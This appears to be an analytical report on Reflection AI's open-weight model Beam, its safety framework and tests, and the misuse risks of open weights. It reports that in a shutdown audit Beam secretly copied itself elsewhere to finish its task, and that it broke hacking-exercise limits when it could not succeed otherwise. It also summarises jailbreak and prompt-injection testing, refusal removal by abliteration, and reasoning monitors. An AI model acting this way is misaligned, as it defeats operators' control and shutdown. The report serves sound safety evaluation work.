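# Reflection AI on the safety of open frontier weights, and the case against

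## Reflection AI, open weights and the release of Beam

Reflection AI is a US company that builds large AI models and publishes their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for anyone to download. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, two researchers from Google DeepMind, founded it in 2024. It released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026, and pitches it as an American alternative to the Chinese models that lead in open weights. Many safety researchers think it is dangerous to publish the weights of highly capable models, because anyone who downloads them can remove the protections and the developer cannot recall them. Most of these objections concern open weights in general and do not name Reflection, and Beam is noticeably less capable than the strongest models in the world.

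### Weights, and what it means to open them

To run a language model, software breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and combines those numbers with billions of others, called weights or parameters, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The developer sets the weights through training, which means running enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through the model and adjusting the weights slightly each time to make better outputs more likely. The resulting weights are stored in a set of files that contain the model's knowledge, its skills and its tendency to refuse certain requests. A person who has these files can run the model and can also change it.

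The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on the developer's or a partner's servers. Customers send requests over the internet and get answers back, so the developer keeps a good deal of control after launch. It can check traffic for signs of abuse, run a classifier (a separate program that flags harmful requests, answers or actions), cut off an account, or replace the model.

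An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own hardware (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). Other organisations can then host and modify the model themselves, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes of Kimi K3, a very large model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Models are usually modified by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. US companies publish weights too. OpenAI did so in August 2025, for the first time since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025).

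People often call all of this "open source", but a fully open model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights. The OLMo models from the research institute Ai2 are the standard example. In its Openness Index, Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, gives a model up to 6 points for availability, meaning access and licence, and up to 12 for transparency about its data, methods and code. A company that releases weights on the most generous terms but discloses none of the rest can therefore earn only a third of the points. Outsiders can test how an open-weight model behaves, but they can't inspect what it was trained on unless the data is released too.

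### From coding agents to an open frontier model

Reflection began by building coding agents, not open models. Both founders had worked at DeepMind on Gemini, Google's main family of models, and specialised in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. They spent their first year out of public view, developing agents that program on their own. When the company introduced itself in March 2025, it planned to build a superintelligent coding system and then extend the method to other work done on computers. Turing Post (2026), a newsletter that interviewed Antonoglou and has followed the company sceptically, points out that Lightspeed, one of the investors, did not mention openness in its announcement.

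Reflection changed direction in October 2025, when it announced a $2 billion funding round and said it was building "frontier open intelligence accessible to all". "Frontier" here means at or near the level of the most capable models of the day. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion in total.

Antonoglou, the chief technology officer, gave Turing Post a technical reason for the change. Reinforcement learning at the frontier needs a very strong base model, and after Meta's Llama 4 disappointed, "the whole Western ecosystem was missing a powerful open base model" that Reflection could use, so the company would have to make one. Asked why it was now building a general agent instead of a coding model, Antonoglou said it was important to have "a general open model in the West" and that none existed.

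These are two separate arguments, and only the second supports publishing a model, because a company that lacks a good base model can train one and keep it private. The case for publishing it rests on the wish for a Western open model and on Reflection AI's broader belief, stated on its research page, that openness keeps the power of superintelligence from being "captured by a few".

Reflection released no downloadable model for a year after the announcement. Its one product was Asimov, an agent launched in July 2025 to help engineers understand large bodies of code. Asimov's launch version ran on other companies' models, according to Chowdhery in *RL for Autonomous Coding*. In March 2026 Turing Post found no models or datasets on Reflection's page on Hugging Face, the site where developers share models. FutureSearch recorded that Reflection had missed its first targets, for early 2026, and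 its median forecast for a release was late January 2027. Beam was released about three months before that forecast date.

### What Reflection released and what it kept

Beam is a text-only model with 501 billion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that a small routing component selects a few of the model's many blocks of parameters for each token, so only about 23 billion parameters are used at each step. Beam therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, but all the weights normally still have to be in memory. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up about a terabyte. That is too much for an ordinary laptop, but a small organisation can rent a server with enough memory. Beam can take in up to a million tokens at once.

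Reflection told Constantin and others that it trained Beam in two stages. The first ran for just under four weeks on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and covered 23.8 trillion tokens of data. The second was four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 chips, during which the model made more than 100 million attempts at tasks. Reflection penalised the model for using more tokens than it needed. Antonoglou told Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, that if a team applies such a penalty naively, the model "will just learn to not solve the task". Beam got better at browsing the web even though the training mix held no browsing tasks, and once it had web access it began on its own to ask other AI models questions.

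Reflection AI announced Beam on 5 October 2026 and gave a few users access through a waitlist while it finished its safety tests. It released the weights on Hugging Face on 16 October. The company judges the risks of a release under a published policy, the Open Safety Framework. FutureSearch reports that in August the White House had finalised an exemption for US open-weight models from security reviews before release.

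The weights came with a fairly full kit for people who want to adapt the model. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*, describes these parts:

- the standard weights, plus several compressed versions that store each number in less space and lose some quality in exchange for cheaper hardware
- fine-tuning recipes, which are code templates for further training
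- tools that measure how a customised version differs from the original in its capabilities and its safety guardrails
- a small "drafter" model that proposes text for Beam to check, which speeds up answers, and ready-made settings for the software that people commonly use to run such models

Beam is an open-weight model rather than a fully open one because Reflection withheld the complete pretraining data and the full training pipeline. Laskin, the chief executive, had told TechCrunch a year earlier that the company would do this.

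Fine-tuning recipes make it easier to change the model in any way, including harmful ones. The measuring tools help customers check whether fine-tuning has damaged the guardrails, but nobody has to run them or act on the results.

The licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that long predates large language models. It lets anyone run, copy, alter and redistribute the model and sell products built on it, free of charge. People who pass the model on must include the licence and the existing notices and say which files they changed. VentureBeat, writing about another company's model under the same licence, called it "uncompromisingly open". Other open-weight licences impose more conditions. Meta published a larger model, Muse Spark Open, one day before Beam's weights appeared. Marshall notes that products built on Muse Spark Open must display its name, and that companies with more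 than $20 million in revenue need a separate agreement before they sell access to it as a service.

Apache 2.0 also places no limits on what the model is used for, whereas some model licences forbid uses such as weapons development or surveillance. Beam's users are still subject to criminal law, but Reflection would have no complaint under the licence against somebody who used the model to write malware. Reflection cannot later withdraw permission for copies already released, because the copyright permission is irrevocable.

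### How capable Beam is

The most widely quoted overall measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, which combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one score. FutureSearch gives Beam's score as 30, which placed it tenth among open-weight models and sixteen points behind the leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

This score may not be directly comparable with the newest figures. On 27 October, eleven days after Beam's release, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt the index with harder tests, most of them private. FutureSearch does not say which version its figure comes from, but a score from Beam's debut would belong to the old one. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may differ because the tests changed, not because the models did. The number 46 appears in both sets of figures, for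 different models, and probably does not mean the same thing in each.

| Index version | Model | Weights | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably before version 5 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | open | 46 | FutureSearch |
| Probably before version 5 | Beam | open | 30 | FutureSearch |
| Version 5, 27 October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | 58 | Artificial Analysis |
| Version 5, 27 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | closed | 57 | Artificial Analysis |
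| Version 5, 27 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | promised, not yet out | 46 | Artificial Analysis |
| Version 5, 27 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | open | 32 | Artificial Analysis |

The new table still allows a rough estimate of Beam's score. The best score for any model with released weights was 32, and Beam's weights were already out. If Artificial Analysis had rescored Beam by then, its score was 32 or lower, at least 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Two closed models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, where Beam has the third-lowest time per task.

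Reflection's own test results fit this picture. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line, it reports 80.1 for Beam and 88.3 for Kimi K3. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software bugs, Beam scored 80.9, ahead of the 77.6 for Inkling, an open model from the US company Thinking Machines Lab. Pogorelec (2026) covered the coding shortfall under the headline *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*. Reflection's main claim is efficiency. It says Beam matches GLM-5.2, an earlier model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on advanced reasoning with roughly three to four times less computing per answer. An outside result, from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test for tax agents, is weak evidence either way. Beam scored 1.2%, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, while several other models failed the test completely.

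Beam's ranking matters to the safety debate because people could already download stronger models before it came out. An objection based on what a release adds to existing tools is weaker against the tenth-ranked model than against the first. But Reflection's declared purpose is to close the gap between open models and the frontier, and Antonoglou told Turing Post that people will not use open models until some are "actually close to the frontier". Beam appears to be the company's only model so far. According to FutureSearch, The Information has reported plans for a larger one in early 2027. FutureSearch estimates an 11% chance that a Reflection model will lead the open-weight ranking at any point before 2028.

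### The intended customers

Reflection wants to earn its money from large companies that build on its models and from governments that want "sovereign AI", meaning systems they control themselves. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes the market as Western companies and governments that cannot or do not want to use Chinese models. There are early signs of interest. FutureSearch lists an agreement with the US Department of Energy that spans 17 national laboratories, agreements covering classified Pentagon networks, and a planned data centre in South Korea with the retail group Shinsegae. It adds that all of these are memoranda with no price attached.

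Such customers want "full control over their AI", in Antonoglou's words. A bank or a defence ministry may need a model that runs on a network outsiders cannot see, that its own staff can retrain, and that no supplier can switch off. Reflection can offer this only by giving up the controls that the developer of a closed model keeps. A national laboratory has security staff who can add their own monitoring and access rules, but an anonymous downloader gets the same files under the same licence and has no reason to add any.

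## What Reflection says about safety and how it tests a model before release

When Reflection announced its turn to open models in October 2025, it defended releasing the weights by arguing that openness makes AI safer. In its view, safety comes from open science, where researchers anywhere can look for faults, rather than from secrecy. The company accepted that widely available models bring their own problems, and promised to invest in evaluation, protection against misuse and standards for deployment.

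The company repeats the argument in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, November 2026), writing that researchers can inspect a model, stress-test it and find its vulnerabilities when its weights are open. Both statements are general, and neither answers a particular critic. Laskin's argument when he unveiled Beam was about ownership. Constantin quotes him as saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open."

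Outside researchers benefit from being able to study Beam without asking permission. But they can do this only after release, so Reflection still needs a way to decide beforehand whether a model is fit to publish.

### How Reflection rates a model

Reflection published its approach to safety in two documents, the Open Safety Framework and the Beam Safety Technical Report, according to its job advertisement *Member of Technical Staff*. It applies the framework to Beam in the safety chapter of the *Beam Model Technical Report*. There, Reflection filters the training data, trains the model to refuse harmful requests, then tests it against other open-weight models and rates the risk.

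The chapter rates four risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. It does not rate radiological and nuclear weapons or mass persuasion, though testers did check whether Beam would help with them.

A Limited rating means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or materially expand threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". Reflection calls this a marginal-risk approach, where marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. In cyber offence, a model is Critical if it contributes decisively to a catastrophic attack or a broad erosion of defences in a way that no released open model or poorly protected frontier model could have. For loss of control, a model may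 be Critical if it resists correction so much that its operators can no longer dependably observe, steer or stop it. Reflection rated Beam Limited in all four areas.

This standard depends on what other developers have released. If one of them publishes a more dangerous model next month, Reflection's next model can be more dangerous too and still count as Limited. There is a sensible reason for the rule, because withholding a model protects few people when they can download an equally capable one. However, if several companies all measure themselves against one another, their models could become much more dangerous over many releases without any one release counting as a material step.

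Reflection does not say in the chapter who assigns the rating, who could overrule it, or what happens to a model rated Critical. It also announced Beam before the safety tests were complete, which is an awkward order if the tests are meant to determine whether a model is released.

### Training Beam to refuse

Reflection trained two specialised models from the same pretrained weights, one for capability and one for safe behaviour, and then trained a single model to imitate both. To make examples for the safety model, Reflection gave a model the company's written safety policy along with a request, and collected several answers with their reasoning. An AI judge removed the answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones, and another model rewrote the remaining reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy. The safety model then learned from these examples without seeing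 the policy, so that it would have to reason about the principles itself.

Reinforcement learning came next, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. It raised the refusal rate for harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but cut the answer rate for harmless ones by 10.5%. Merging the two models then erased roughly half of the gain in refusals and recovered most of the lost helpfulness.

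### Biological and chemical weapons

Reflection compared Beam with 12 other open-weight models on biology tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. On three of the four knowledge tests, a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. The fourth, World-Class Biology, requires free-form answers.

| Knowledge test | Beam | Best model | Expert reference | Beam's rank of 13 |
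|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | Kimi K3, 59.3% | 33% | 8 |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | Kimi K3, 47.9% | 14% | 8 |
| Virology, text questions only | 52% | GLM-5.2, 56.4% | 21.1% | joint 3 |
| Human pathogens | 61% | Beam | 31% | 1 |

The last row shows how the relative yardstick works. Beam came first on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, scoring almost twice the expert reference. But the top five models were within a percentage point of each other, so Beam added little to what was already available.

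Two further tests gave the models tools and a longer task. In one, Beam had to divide a DNA sequence into fragments that a laboratory could order and rejoin, and it succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts. In the other, it had to disguise hazardous sequences to pass DNA suppliers' screening, and it never refused. Its average score was 27.9%, eleventh of 13. If we count only the best of its three attempts at each sequence, it scored 51.6% and came fifth. The second score seems closer to the real risk, since a person with bad intentions can try more than once.

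Beam refused more often when SecureBio asked its questions as plain requests. It declined 64.6% of 398 high-risk prompts that a general-purpose assistant should decline. Only Muse Glimmer declined more, at 77.1%, and most of the other models declined fewer than 36%. Beam engaged with about a third of the prompts, although the scoring counts any substantive attempt as an answer, even a wrong one.

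Reflection also ran a trial in which twenty people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans against 14 weighted criteria. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56 and accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

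Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material help. I would make a weaker claim, that the trial found no sign that Beam helps novices more than Kimi K3 does. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot measure what either model adds to an ordinary web search. One high score in ten is also hard to dismiss when the danger comes from rare individuals. Reflection notes that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

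Reflection had less evidence on chemical weapons. It used one public multiple-choice test of 408 questions, on which Beam scored 62.4% and the other models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. It also considered refusal tests and outside testing, but had no trial with people.

### Cyber offence

Reflection gave Beam 50 hacking puzzles from the security-testing company Irregular. In each, a model works alone in an isolated computer environment and can run up to 1,000 commands to find a hidden string of text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy puzzles and about half of the 21 medium ones. Only one other model solved as many or more of the 14 hard puzzles. Beam did not solve the one expert puzzle.

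This profile is odd, because most of the models solved nearly all the easy puzzles. The set-up may have held Beam back, since Reflection ran the tests in its own agent software, Mirror, which it had not tuned for hacking. Reflection concedes that better software could raise the score materially, but argues that the drop between the medium and hard puzzles is too steep for this to change the rating.

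Irregular ran a separate evaluation, in which Beam succeeded in 43% to 60% of attempts at individual tasks, depending on the category, but completed none of the long scenarios that imitate a whole operation. Irregular judged that Beam, as tested, could give skilled operators limited help with narrow tasks but did not materially change the threat landscape.

### Loss of control

Reflection tested whether Beam would undermine human control in 16 scenarios where the model, while doing an ordinary task, gets a chance to weaken some control over itself. The task never requires it to do so. Another AI model simulated the surroundings and graded the transcripts from 1 to 10, with 7 or more counting as a clear violation. Reflection ran each scenario 20 times and discarded runs in which, for example, the model seemed to detect that it was in a test.

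Beam never resisted shutdown or disabled oversight. It sometimes read a protected answer key, but only after working out the answers itself. The worrying result is the rate of 0.3 for "unauthorized persistence", which covers three scenarios but comes entirely from one. In that scenario, Beam learns that it will be shut down permanently before its job is finished. Without telling anyone, it starts copying itself to an outside workspace so that a copy can finish the work. It had usually acknowledged beforehand that this was not allowed.

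If the three scenarios kept similar numbers of valid runs, a combined rate of 0.3 means that Beam did this in most runs of that one scenario. Reflection calls Beam's rates low and stresses that the behaviour was aimed at finishing the task, not at self-preservation. This distinction helps predict when the behaviour will recur, but an operator who has ordered a shutdown ends up with an unauthorised copy either way. However, some of the comparison models scored zero only because they failed to detect that the shutdown would interrupt their work. The audits also measure what Beam attempts in a simulation, and Reflection did not establish that Beam could escape from a real system.

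Beam broke rules for a similar reason in a test by Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. Beam stayed within the permitted limits in all five runs of a hacking exercise that it could solve that way, but exceeded them in four of five runs when it could not finish otherwise. These samples are tiny, but the results are consistent with the copying scenario.

Reflection also checked whether an AI monitor could catch such behaviour by reading Beam's reasoning. The monitor could usually tell when Beam was deliberately underperforming, but it was much worse at spotting when Beam had changed an ethical judgement to agree with the user. Outside the jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into ignoring its limits, Beam's output mentioned a possible test about as often as it did on ordinary prompts. That is mildly reassuring, although a model can detect signs of a test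 without mentioning them.

The most realistic test is still running. Andon Labs, which studies how AI systems behave when they run businesses, has put Beam in charge of a vending business in the cafeteria of Reflection's New York office. Beam sets prices, finds suppliers and arranges deliveries, and staff can talk to it over Slack. Andon Labs caps Beam's spending and requires a human to approve bank transfers. Andon Labs will track the business's net worth, how often people have to step in, and any attempts by Beam to deceive people, get around controls or gather more power than the business needs. In a second phase, Beam will run a small closed economy in which it can issue its own currency and make loans, and some participants may work against it. Reflection lists "live-deployment evidence" among its grounds for interpreting the audit scores, but it gives no results from the trial, so the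 trial cannot yet support the Limited rating.

### Everyday refusals

Reflection's headline safety figures come from its own test suite, Iris Safety Evaluations, which covers 15 categories of harm, including biological weapons, fraud and self-harm. Each category has 100 human-written conversations, and in about half of them the user tries to get round the model's limits. A response to a harmful request passes if Beam refuses or "pivots" by helping with something safer instead.

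| Type of request | Passing response | Beam's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | answers | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but permissible | answers | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with an ambiguous or innocent framing | refuses or pivots | 83.4% |
| Clearly harmful | refuses or pivots | 94.7% |

Overall, Beam refused 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open-weight models compared, and answered 81.5% of harmless ones. It seems to be less helpful only on sensitive subjects. On 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, Beam refused 2.3%, about the same share as competing models.

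Reflection created Iris and used it to track Beam throughout safety training. The rule that rewarded Beam during that training also resembles Iris's scoring rule. The Iris result could still be right, but I would put more weight on SecureBio's test, where Beam declined far fewer dangerous requests. Even on Iris, Beam's lowest refusal rate was for biological weapons, at 83.3%.

Beam also looks less unusual when it acts as an agent. In one part of Iris, an automated user starts with a legitimate job and then pushes towards a harmful goal for up to 15 turns. Beam went along with the harmful goal in 14.5% of cases. Five other models did better, including Kimi K3 at 7.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 4.4%, although both refuse less often than Beam in conversation. This part of Iris leaves out weapons of mass destruction and hacking because Reflection found them hard to simulate realistically.

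Agents also face prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In two tests using one fixed type of attack, the hidden instructions succeeded against Beam in 3.1% and 3.6% of attempts. A short written policy in Mirror cut those rates to 0.3% and zero. People who run Beam in other software get that protection only if they add something similar.

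### Outside testers, and a test that is missing

Besides Irregular, Reflection hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts at each harmful goal. Individual attempts rarely worked, but over many attempts Shade succeeded in most of the scenarios involving hacking, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, and in fewer than half of the biological and chemical ones. The contractors Handshake and Mercor added 1,500 hours of attacks by people, and Reflection used the failures from earlier rounds in training.

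Reflection names no government body that tested Beam, and the White House exemption meant none had to. The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart helped Gray Swan build a public competition on prompt injection, which is different from examining the model.

All these results describe Beam as Reflection built it. The company repeated Iris on compressed copies and found almost no change, and it tried instructions that told the model to ignore its safety training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* doesn't describe any tests of a copy with the refusals removed, or a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer trains its own model towards harm before release to see how dangerous it could become.

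### Who decides, and who can check

Reflection AI's job advertisements give the clearest hint about who checks a release for safety. Reflection AI's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), dated 13 January, advertised for a safety lead. According to a copy of the advertisement, this person would check that every release met the lab's risk thresholds before it shipped, "serving as a critical gatekeeper for our open weight releases". In May, Reflection AI's *Research Program Manager* (2026) advertised for someone to build the foundations of the company's evaluations and set up safety operations. The later safety advertisement, which mentions Beam, starts with a different duty, improving the model's safety training.

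The advertisements don't prove that Reflection changed the job from controlling releases to training models. The first was for a safety lead and the later one for an ordinary member of the safety staff, so they may describe two jobs that exist side by side. They are decent evidence of what Reflection wanted at the time, but they don't show whether it hired anyone or whether that person could have stopped Beam. A job board listed the safety lead's post again on 10 June, less than four months before Beam's announcement, but boards often recirculate old advertisements, so the listing may be older than it looks. The later advertisement is labelled "Posted 6+ months ago", which makes it look older than it is, since its text refers to a safety report on a model that Reflection announced only in October.

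Even with a strong gatekeeper, Reflection would still be judging itself by rules it wrote. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, objects that companies across the industry decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. It calls for government agencies to set a hazard scale and for independent examiners to work inside the companies. The objection applies to Reflection, which chose the measure, the models to compare Beam with and the outside testers, and then assigned the rating.

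Reflection can answer this objection better than a closed developer can, because its weights are open. Anyone with enough hardware can now rerun the public tests on Beam and publish a different conclusion, and the company has promised to release Iris as well. But Irregular's puzzles remain private so that models can't memorise the answers. Outside checks also start late. Reflection was already writing about "the lab's risk thresholds" in January 2026, but outsiders had no model to test against them until October.

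Outsiders cannot confirm what Beam learned from because Reflection has withheld the pretraining data. On cyber offence, the company says it curated the training data to exclude malware code and hacking know-how. But in describing its pretraining filters, it mentions duplicates, personal information and sexual content, and leaves detection "for individual harms" to future models. The two passages may refer to different stages of training.

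## Misuse: whether safeguards hold when anyone can change the model

Reflection tested Beam as the company built it, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without outside checks and retrain it until it stops refusing. Critics raise this objection against open frontier weights in general, and their evidence comes from other companies' models. The objection still applies to Beam because it concerns what anyone with a model's weights can do.

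### What a downloader can switch off

Developers of closed models rely on several layers of protection. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, covers five: filtering the training data, training the model to behave safely, monitoring how people use it, controlling who gets access, and evaluating it before release. The layers back each other up, so a classifier can still catch a dangerous answer that the model should have refused to write.

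Monitoring and access control require an intermediary between the user and the model, and there is none when people run the weights on their own hardware. A developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. The only protections left are those inside the weights, namely gaps in the model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse.

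A recent test of a closed model indicates how much the outer layers matter. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied several variants of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. An early variant with only the classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help getting round the screening of DNA orders, while the variants with full safeguards always refused. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied an updated variant before the public release on 17 November, and it refused every such request even without classifiers. Beam never refused in a similar test, and a downloaded copy has no outer layer to block what the model fails to refuse.

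People can also remove the refusals trained into the weights. A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, and later safety training mainly teaches it when to withhold that knowledge. Someone can undo the safety training by fine-tuning the model on different examples, or by abliteration, altering the weights directly to stop the model refusing. Both methods leave most of the knowledge intact. In 2023 researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter open model to about 1% for less than $200. Beam is seven times larger and would presumably cost more to alter, but probably not enough to stop an organised group.

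Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which well-meant fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in relatively safe models. Reflection had a mild version of this problem when merging two models undid part of Beam's safety training.

Attackers do not have to do any of this themselves, because one capable person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result for everyone else to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models have already been fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. They also report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. That is probably the clearest case of altered weights causing large-scale harm, although image models typically need far less hardware than Beam.

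Safeguards on closed models also fail. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeds 2.9% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can keep trying, but the developer can see repeated attempts and fix the weakness. With downloaded weights, an attacker only has to remove the safeguards once to have a model that complies every time.

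### Evidence from other open models

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Reflection pitched Beam against, on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on these tasks and refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk," meaning that safeguards matter as much as capability.

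The model tested here came with few working safeguards in these areas, so the result is weak evidence about how well safeguards survive tampering. The Next Web, which took the findings from TechCrunch, also doesn't give the number of tasks, and "none" means less if there were only a few. GLM-5.2 is a poor stand-in for Beam on safeguards, because Beam refuses many dangerous biology requests and Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

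A July 2026 pilot test of terrorist misuse addresses the objection more directly because it included altered models. Counter-terrorism researchers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Every request was harmful and consisted of a single question, with no follow-up and no attempt to trick the model. About a third of the responses gave help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Two of the models were copies whose safety training other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

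Two models are a small sample, but the direction of the result is hardly surprising. Among the unaltered models, Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, so openness did not determine how well a model behaved. An open developer can therefore train a model to refuse about as well as a closed developer can, and the difference appears when someone tries to undo the training. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the researchers' list, and the researchers regard their figures as lower bounds because real users ask again after a refusal.

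The same researchers note, in favour of large open models, that removing refusals at frontier scale may not work and can damage performance, so an attacker may end up with a noticeably worse model. But size alone is not a reliable defence. Others have already shown targeted removal of refusals on Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, about twice as many as Beam.

There is now a commercial market for such models. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes a Palo Alto startup, itself called Abliteration, that launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. Z.ai had released the original the month before. The startup advertises its version for offensive hacking and security testing that other models refuse to do, and says that reasoning, coding and agent skills "carry over unchanged". The pilot's researchers give reason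 to doubt that sales claim.

Some of the demand is legitimate. Gizmodo notes that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology, and people who test networks for a living need a model that will discuss attacks. The startup also keeps some limits on text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. But these limits are one company's choice, and its customers don't need to know how to alter a model.

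None of these three cases involved Beam, and no independent test of an altered Beam seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The closest to a neutral measure is the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which covers 56 models and combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would do the same, but it does not alter the weights. Reflection is one of the index's many partners, and one of the five component tests, Iris Safety-AA, appears to be adapted from Reflection's own suite. A good score would be some evidence of how well Beam ordinarily refuses harmful requests, but very little evidence of how a copy with its safeguards removed would behave.

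### Testing the model an attacker would have

A developer can learn what an altered copy of its model could do by making one before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it published in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to bypass their refusals or optimise them directly for harm, and that the company could not then add protections or revoke access.

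OpenAI therefore tested what an attacker could do by training internal versions of the larger model, which has about 117 billion parameters, to cause harm through hacking and through biological and chemical weapons. It used its own training systems, which it calls field-leading, so few attackers could have done better. It did not release the altered versions.

The company then measured the results against its Preparedness Framework, which defines dangerous levels of capability. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" level in either area. OpenAI also compared the altered model with other open-weight models on biology. In most evaluations, at least one existing model with no harmful training came close to matching it.

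The biology comparison was demanding for OpenAI because it compared a version of gpt-oss retrained to be as harmful as possible with unmodified rival models. If OpenAI had retrained the rivals in the same way, gpt-oss would probably have added even less to what they could do. But OpenAI did not compare gpt-oss with other open models on hacking. It also set the thresholds and judged the results itself, although it took outside feedback on the process. And it tested only with 2025 training methods, although anyone who has the weights can apply later ones.

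Meta chose a narrower test for Code World Model (CWM), an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters that writes and reasons about code. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares it with three other open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b. CWM solved 10 of 40 hacking puzzles in one public set, and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four took over any of ten practice machines. Meta concluded that releasing CWM was unlikely to add much to the risks from models already available.

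Meta left harmful fine-tuning out of its test of hacking ability because it assumed that a potential malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend given the trade in models stripped of their safeguards, since a user without expertise can get an altered model from someone who has it. Meta acknowledges that a fuller test would include harmful fine-tuning and says it intends to add this.

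The hacking results also hint at what such an omission can hide. Although gpt-oss-120b solved more of the easy puzzles than any other model, it solved none of the hard ones. Meta noticed that it sometimes outlined a strategy without carrying it out, and suspects that these "soft refusals" lowered its score. The scores alone don't prove this, since the other three models each solved only one of the eight hard puzzles. But testing only the shipped model is not enough, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, and an attacker can retrain it to stop refusing.

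CWM is small, and Meta's conclusion may well be right anyway. If larger models with similar or better scores are already available, and people can alter those too, a retrained CWM would have to improve a great deal to add to the risk of misuse.

### How Beam's tests measure up

Reflection went further than Meta in running a trial with people, but its technical report on Beam doesn't describe any version trained to be harmful. How this omission affects the results depends on the test. Beam's score in the DNA screening exercise already reflects a model that doesn't refuse, though harmful fine-tuning might still make the model more capable.

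The trial with novices is harder to interpret. The Beam group scored lower than the Kimi K3 group, which may be because Beam had less relevant knowledge or because it refused more often. If refusals played a part, people using a copy altered to refuse less could do better than the trial suggests.

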